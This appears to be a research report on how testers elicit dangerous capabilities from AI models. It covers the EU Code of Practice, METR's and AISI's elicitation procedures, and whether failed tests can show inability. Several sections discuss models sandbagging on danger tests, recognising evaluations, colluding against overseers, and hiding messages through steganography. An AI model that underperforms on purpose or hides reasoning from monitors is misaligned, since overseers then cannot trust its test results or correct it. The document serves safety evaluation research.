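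The result also changes with the task. In a separate study in AISI's report, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible ones compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean about 54% of the model group had too. Language models are best at writing, and the participants did not have to carry out their instructions. The contrast with Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that much of the difficulty for novices is in turning a good plan into a working experiment.

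Trained users might get considerably more from the same models. They can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, and they already have the manual skills. Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers, and think the difference in expertise may explain their own weaker results. The exercise with Mythos 5.2 on biological and chemical problems also suggests this, but it relies on participants' guesses about how they would have done without the model, which can be unreliable. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without models became more confident over time that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less confident that it did.

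The models have also changed since the trial, which used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better tools built on the models. The trial is still good evidence about what an untrained person could do with the models of that time, which matters if the main worry is that AI will give many more people dangerous skills.

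A trial could separate the model's contribution from the user's by recruiting novices and trained biologists and randomly giving half of each group access to the same model. If only the biologists benefited, the novices' null result would reflect their limited skill at using the model or at laboratory work. Giving some novices an expert to write their prompts would help distinguish these explanations. Such a trial would have to be large, because successes are rare among novices. Researchers would need about 320 novices with the model and 320 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

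## What testing rules require and what a failed attempt can show

A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities may only reflect weak elicitation, so developers and regulators need to know how thorough the testers were before they treat a model as safe to release. Several documents now set out how hard testers should try, and some developers report what they did.

### The European requirement

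The most formal requirement is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code as one way to meet their obligations under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026.

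Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Signatories must use methods that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. The appendix lists more computation, better harnesses and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as examples, so a signatory doesn't have to use them all. It also sets two minimum standards.

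- Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study.
- Testers must match the model's expected use, including the tools and harness of any product the developer plans to build on it.

A signatory has to meet both standards, and either can be the more demanding one. Suppose a developer plans to sell a model as a customer-service assistant with no access to a command line. A criminal group might connect the same model to hacking tools, so a test that copied the product would miss the danger. But if the developer sells the model inside an excellent coding agent, the product may bring out more ability than the criminals could with their own harness.

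The general duty to minimise under-elicitation could require more than either. The Code's glossary defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", without specifying who would attain them or at what cost. The Code is more specific about outsiders who might attack a developer's own systems, describing them as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If testers assumed the same budget for cyber misusers, it would cover more than 5,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, compared with the 12 that AISI completed.

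Under the Code, developers should also give testers access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. Testers also need engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. At least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most tests.

Outside testers have often had much less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and the testing organization Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access adds the model's full internal activity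 and the ability to fine-tune the model. An outside team without white-box access therefore can't use one of the methods in Appendix 3.2. Developers have reason to be careful, because a tester could misuse a helpful-only model or leak what fine-tuning revealed. Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces and legal agreements could probably keep these risks manageable.

### METR's procedure and the UK protocol

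METR gives testers more detailed guidance. In an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own, METR (2024) judges elicitation by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's results. METR's accompanying guidelines describe how to elicit results that another team could not improve in this way.

1. Testers divide their tasks into a development set, which they use to improve the agent, and a test set, which they keep for the final measurement.
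2. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and give it the best harness available.
3. They run the development tasks, find out why the agent failed, and sort the failures by how easily more elicitation could fix them.
4. They fix what they can and repeat the process. They may stop once they have dealt with all the easily fixed failures and either every other major kind of failure or the five most important kinds.
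5. They run the test set, correct any easily fixed failures that appear there, and leave the rest as failures.

METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small change would remove it on almost any task. Examples include an ethical refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to overcome real failures on the development set, but must not repair them during the final test. Some failures are tradeoffs, because fixing them on one task would cause failures on another. For example, checking every step may help an agent avoid mistakes but make it run out of tokens. Testers can treat a tradeoff as spurious, or try to reduce the failures in development and accept those that remain.

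How testers handle spurious failures can change a score considerably. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 40 runs, refuses in 6 and fails in 24 for other reasons. Its raw success rate is 25%. Excluding the refusals, as Harding and Sharadin would, raises it to 29%. METR also allows testers to count spurious failures as successes, which gives 40%. The 40% figure is a cautious choice for a danger test but would be a poor estimate of how well the model works.

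Because these judgments affect the result, METR wants a third party to be able to check the record of each failed run. If the score falls a lot after testers remove or repeat runs, METR regards this as evidence that they have manipulated the test. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether it reveals the hidden ability.

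The protocol sets the minimum computing cost at twice the cost of a person's labor on the task. For a 20-hour task at an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that is $4,000 per attempt. To show that a model is below a threshold, testers must keep running the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below it, or else treat the model as above it. They must also correct for stopping early, since checking the result after every round gives them more chances to stop at a lucky result.

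Even then, METR does not compare the measured score directly with the threshold. Testers first add a safety margin for improvements that others might make later. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to over a week of work, with each level four times as long as the one before. Testers add up the success rates at all levels to get L, and convert the sum to a horizon in hours:

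H = 4^L / 60

Adding up the success rates at each difficulty level is simpler than fitting a curve to the results, as other horizon estimates do. In one of METR's examples, a model's success rates from the easiest level to the hardest are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their sum, L, is 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Suppose better elicitation would add 8 percentage points at each of four levels, as many points as METR's own improvements added in its early experiments with GPT-4. L would rise to 3.66 and the horizon to about 2.7 hours. If the danger threshold were two hours, the model would pass on its measured score but fail once this margin was included.

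Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe the margin is large enough. METR does not ask them to rule out every surprise, because if another team tried 100 strategies, one might work very well, and the first team could not have known which. METR suggests checking the declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the score.

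METR presents these guidelines as informed guesses. When it wrote them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether its categories of failure behave as expected. The distinction between spurious and real failures also depends on current knowledge, since a failure with no obvious fix today may have one next year.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes a checklist with similar aims. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline and a method of analysis and run a small pilot study. They keep training and test data apart, fix glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They record what did not help as well as what did, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as 5 to 20 times more training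 computation would have. But it describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and treats the more creative parts of the checklist as norms that are still developing.

These practices are spreading to third-party evaluators. Guidance for them from an international network, NAAIMES (2026), includes elicitation experiments in test design.

### What developers report

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published reports with Appendix 3.2. It found no mention of elicitation methods for five models: Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The table shows what the institute recorded for the other three.

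| Model | Helpful-only version | Other fine-tuning | Several attempts | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | In weapons tests | None listed | 5 in a virology test | Flexible token limits in cyber tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Yes, tests not specified | Custom training, tests not specified | 12 in cyber tests | None listed |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | None listed | None listed | 10 to 50 in cyber tests | Number and length of runs in AI research tests |

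The five missing entries show poor reporting but not necessarily poor testing, because a developer may have done more than it published. The comparison also can't establish whether a company broke the rules, since signing the Code is voluntary and the Commission was not yet enforcing the law.

Differences in the number of attempts make results hard to compare. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one success in 5 attempts, 46% in 12 and 92% in 50. Google DeepMind's budgets for AI research tasks are easier to interpret. It made either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way, so readers can see whether longer runs or more runs worked better.

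In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The released model refused, which shows only that its safeguards worked on those requests. The helpful-only version did not refuse, but it still performed well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. This is much better evidence that the model lacked the ability, though it still depends on the tools and prompts Anthropic used. In September, Anthropic ran the same kind of test on a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1.

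Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the experts needed for a novel weapon relied more heavily on people. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on chemical and biological risk, agrees that the model probably did not reach that threshold. But it says the judgment depends too much on subjective evaluations by a few experts, and it suspects that Anthropic elicited the model poorly in one of the automated tests.

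OpenAI reached the opposite kind of conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model's cybersecurity ability as Critical, meaning that "with the right tools and access" the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AISI's Zero Energy test supports the rating. Weak elicitation could not have produced the model's successes there, so nobody has to prove that the testers tried hard enough. The details of elicitation matter much more when a developer reports that a model failed.

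### From failure to inability

In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. This argument relies on evidence of what a model cannot do, which is harder to obtain than evidence of what it can do.

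Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Let T be the set of methods the tester has tried, M the set of methods open to a misuser, and s(m) the model's success rate with method m. If the misuser could use every method in T, then

max s(m) over T ≤ max s(m) over M

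The tester's best result is a lower bound on what the misuser could achieve. It is also an upper bound only if one of the tester's methods works at least as well as every method available to the misuser. Whether this holds depends on how hard the tester tried, what access each side has and what methods people may invent later.

Barnett and Thiergart illustrate how far a first attempt can fall short with a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. After another team built a new harness called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several.

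Even when a tester uses a single method, every attempt may also fail by chance. If 60 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 5%. But the true rate could still be 4%, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. Testers don't need to know the most a model could do if they can show they are better at bringing out its abilities than any likely attacker. A helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune may give them that advantage, but they lose it if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this standard, especially against states, whose own abilities are secret.

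Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes a similar argument and calls the method human-bounding elicitation. A team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model. If a developer employs 100 full-time specialists and the realistic threat is a handful of lone terrorists, the team probably has more labor and skill than the terrorists. If the team fails, the terrorists probably will too, as long as conditions stay the same. Redwood recommends repeating the tests as better harnesses and training methods appear. A developer that keeps the weights secure can then respond if the model becomes more dangerous.

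The argument is weaker when the concern is what a model might do on its own, because a model that behaves differently after release may use abilities that no tester brought out. Redwood calls the attempt to limit this risk "generalization-bounding elicitation" and describes two ways to do it.

One way to reduce sandbagging in a test is to prompt a helpful-only model. General training to be helpful should remove any habit of underperforming that also appears during that training, such as reluctance to help with harmful tasks. But it may not affect a model that underperforms only on a few important danger tests. The developer would need separate evidence that such narrow sandbagging is unlikely, and could check whether the model can think of sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails tasks that are easier than ones it solves.

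Redwood judged that the models of its time were not capable enough for narrow sandbagging, but developers can't assume the same of later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It also warns that finding no failures in alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

The other way is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test. This works if a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, where training can correct it. Developers may have too few tasks to ensure this. Redwood gives a hypothetical example of ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. One of them is collusion, in which models secretly cooperate against their overseers. If a model sandbags only on collusion,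 there is a 50% chance that collusion will be in the test set, and training will never correct the sandbagging.

Fine-tuning also needs good examples to imitate or a reliable way to recognize success. Steganography, hiding a message inside ordinary text, may offer neither. There are many ways to do it, and Redwood points out that people may not guess which ones suit a model. A model that fails with the methods people think of may therefore still succeed with another. This gives some support to the commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, which argues that several of OpenAI's claims about what Astra cannot do, including steganography, seem unjustified.

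Experiments with password-locked models can test an elicitation method, but only on abilities that the experimenters already know how to unlock. Redwood still considers success on several kinds of planted concealment reasonably strong evidence for the method, because removing the instruction "do not try" should take little training however the model acquired it. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic because no one can supply training examples of a skill that people don't have. The two positions are fairly close on abilities that people can demonstrate and check, but differ more on superhuman ones.

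The LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* includes a later, more optimistic estimate that the elicitation gap has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of what models can easily do. The same argument proposes a rough upper bound for messy tasks that are hard to grade: assume that a model could do them as well as it does the kinds of task it was trained on. If a model completes 80% of day-long programming tasks but only 50% of day-long research tasks, a cautious tester would use 80% for both.

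AISI's finding that better harnesses now add less than they did in 2024 fits this view, although AISI could not tell why. The proposed bound assumes that models have no special talent for the messy tasks, and it applies only at budgets like those used in training. Developers can reasonably use it for planning, but it could not rule out a rare ability that matters greatly.

### Realistic misusers and worst cases

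Greater effort by testers can also make a result harder to interpret. A team of experts with unlimited money could fine-tune a model on worked attacks, build special tools and correct its mistakes. Their success might be weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do with the model, and might be due more to their own skill than to the model. Barnett and Thiergart note that skilled attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to put a lot of effort into a model no better than they are, unless the model saves them money or lets them attack on a much larger scale.

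Unlimited effort also makes thresholds arbitrary. If success keeps rising with the token budget, as it did on AISI's cyber tasks, a developer could get the result it wanted by choosing where to stop. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* adds the practical objection to the Code that bringing out a model's capabilities now takes considerable computation and time.

Developers can save effort by testing less thoroughly while a model is clearly harmless. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts weak elicitation as long as the developer will be testing properly by the time a model becomes dangerous. The developer then needs a wide margin, because a weak test may not show that the model is nearing the threshold.

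For more capable models, a threshold can specify the misuser. AISI's protocol describes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. Suppose a model completes an attack 5% of the time for a novice, 35% for ten professionals with €1 million and 70% for a state. A threshold of 30% means little unless it specifies which of these misusers it applies to. If it applies to the ten professionals, testers can measure it and others can dispute it, and this model exceeds it. Testers need this kind of detail to apply the Code's requirement to match relevant misusers consistently.

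This standard is a sensible limit for misuse, but it has to cover the most capable people likely to try, not the average user. The number of users also matters. If one user in a million would discover a prompt that gets around a model's weaknesses, a team of 100 testers would almost certainly miss it, but about ten of 10 million users would find it. METR therefore recommends considering many different approaches when a developer plans a wide release. It also wants developers to consider, before publishing a model's weights, how others might fine-tune it. A company that keeps its weights private can repeat the tests next year and restrict access if the results get worse. Once it publishes them, it can't take back the copies, so its safety margin has to cover methods that don't exist yet.
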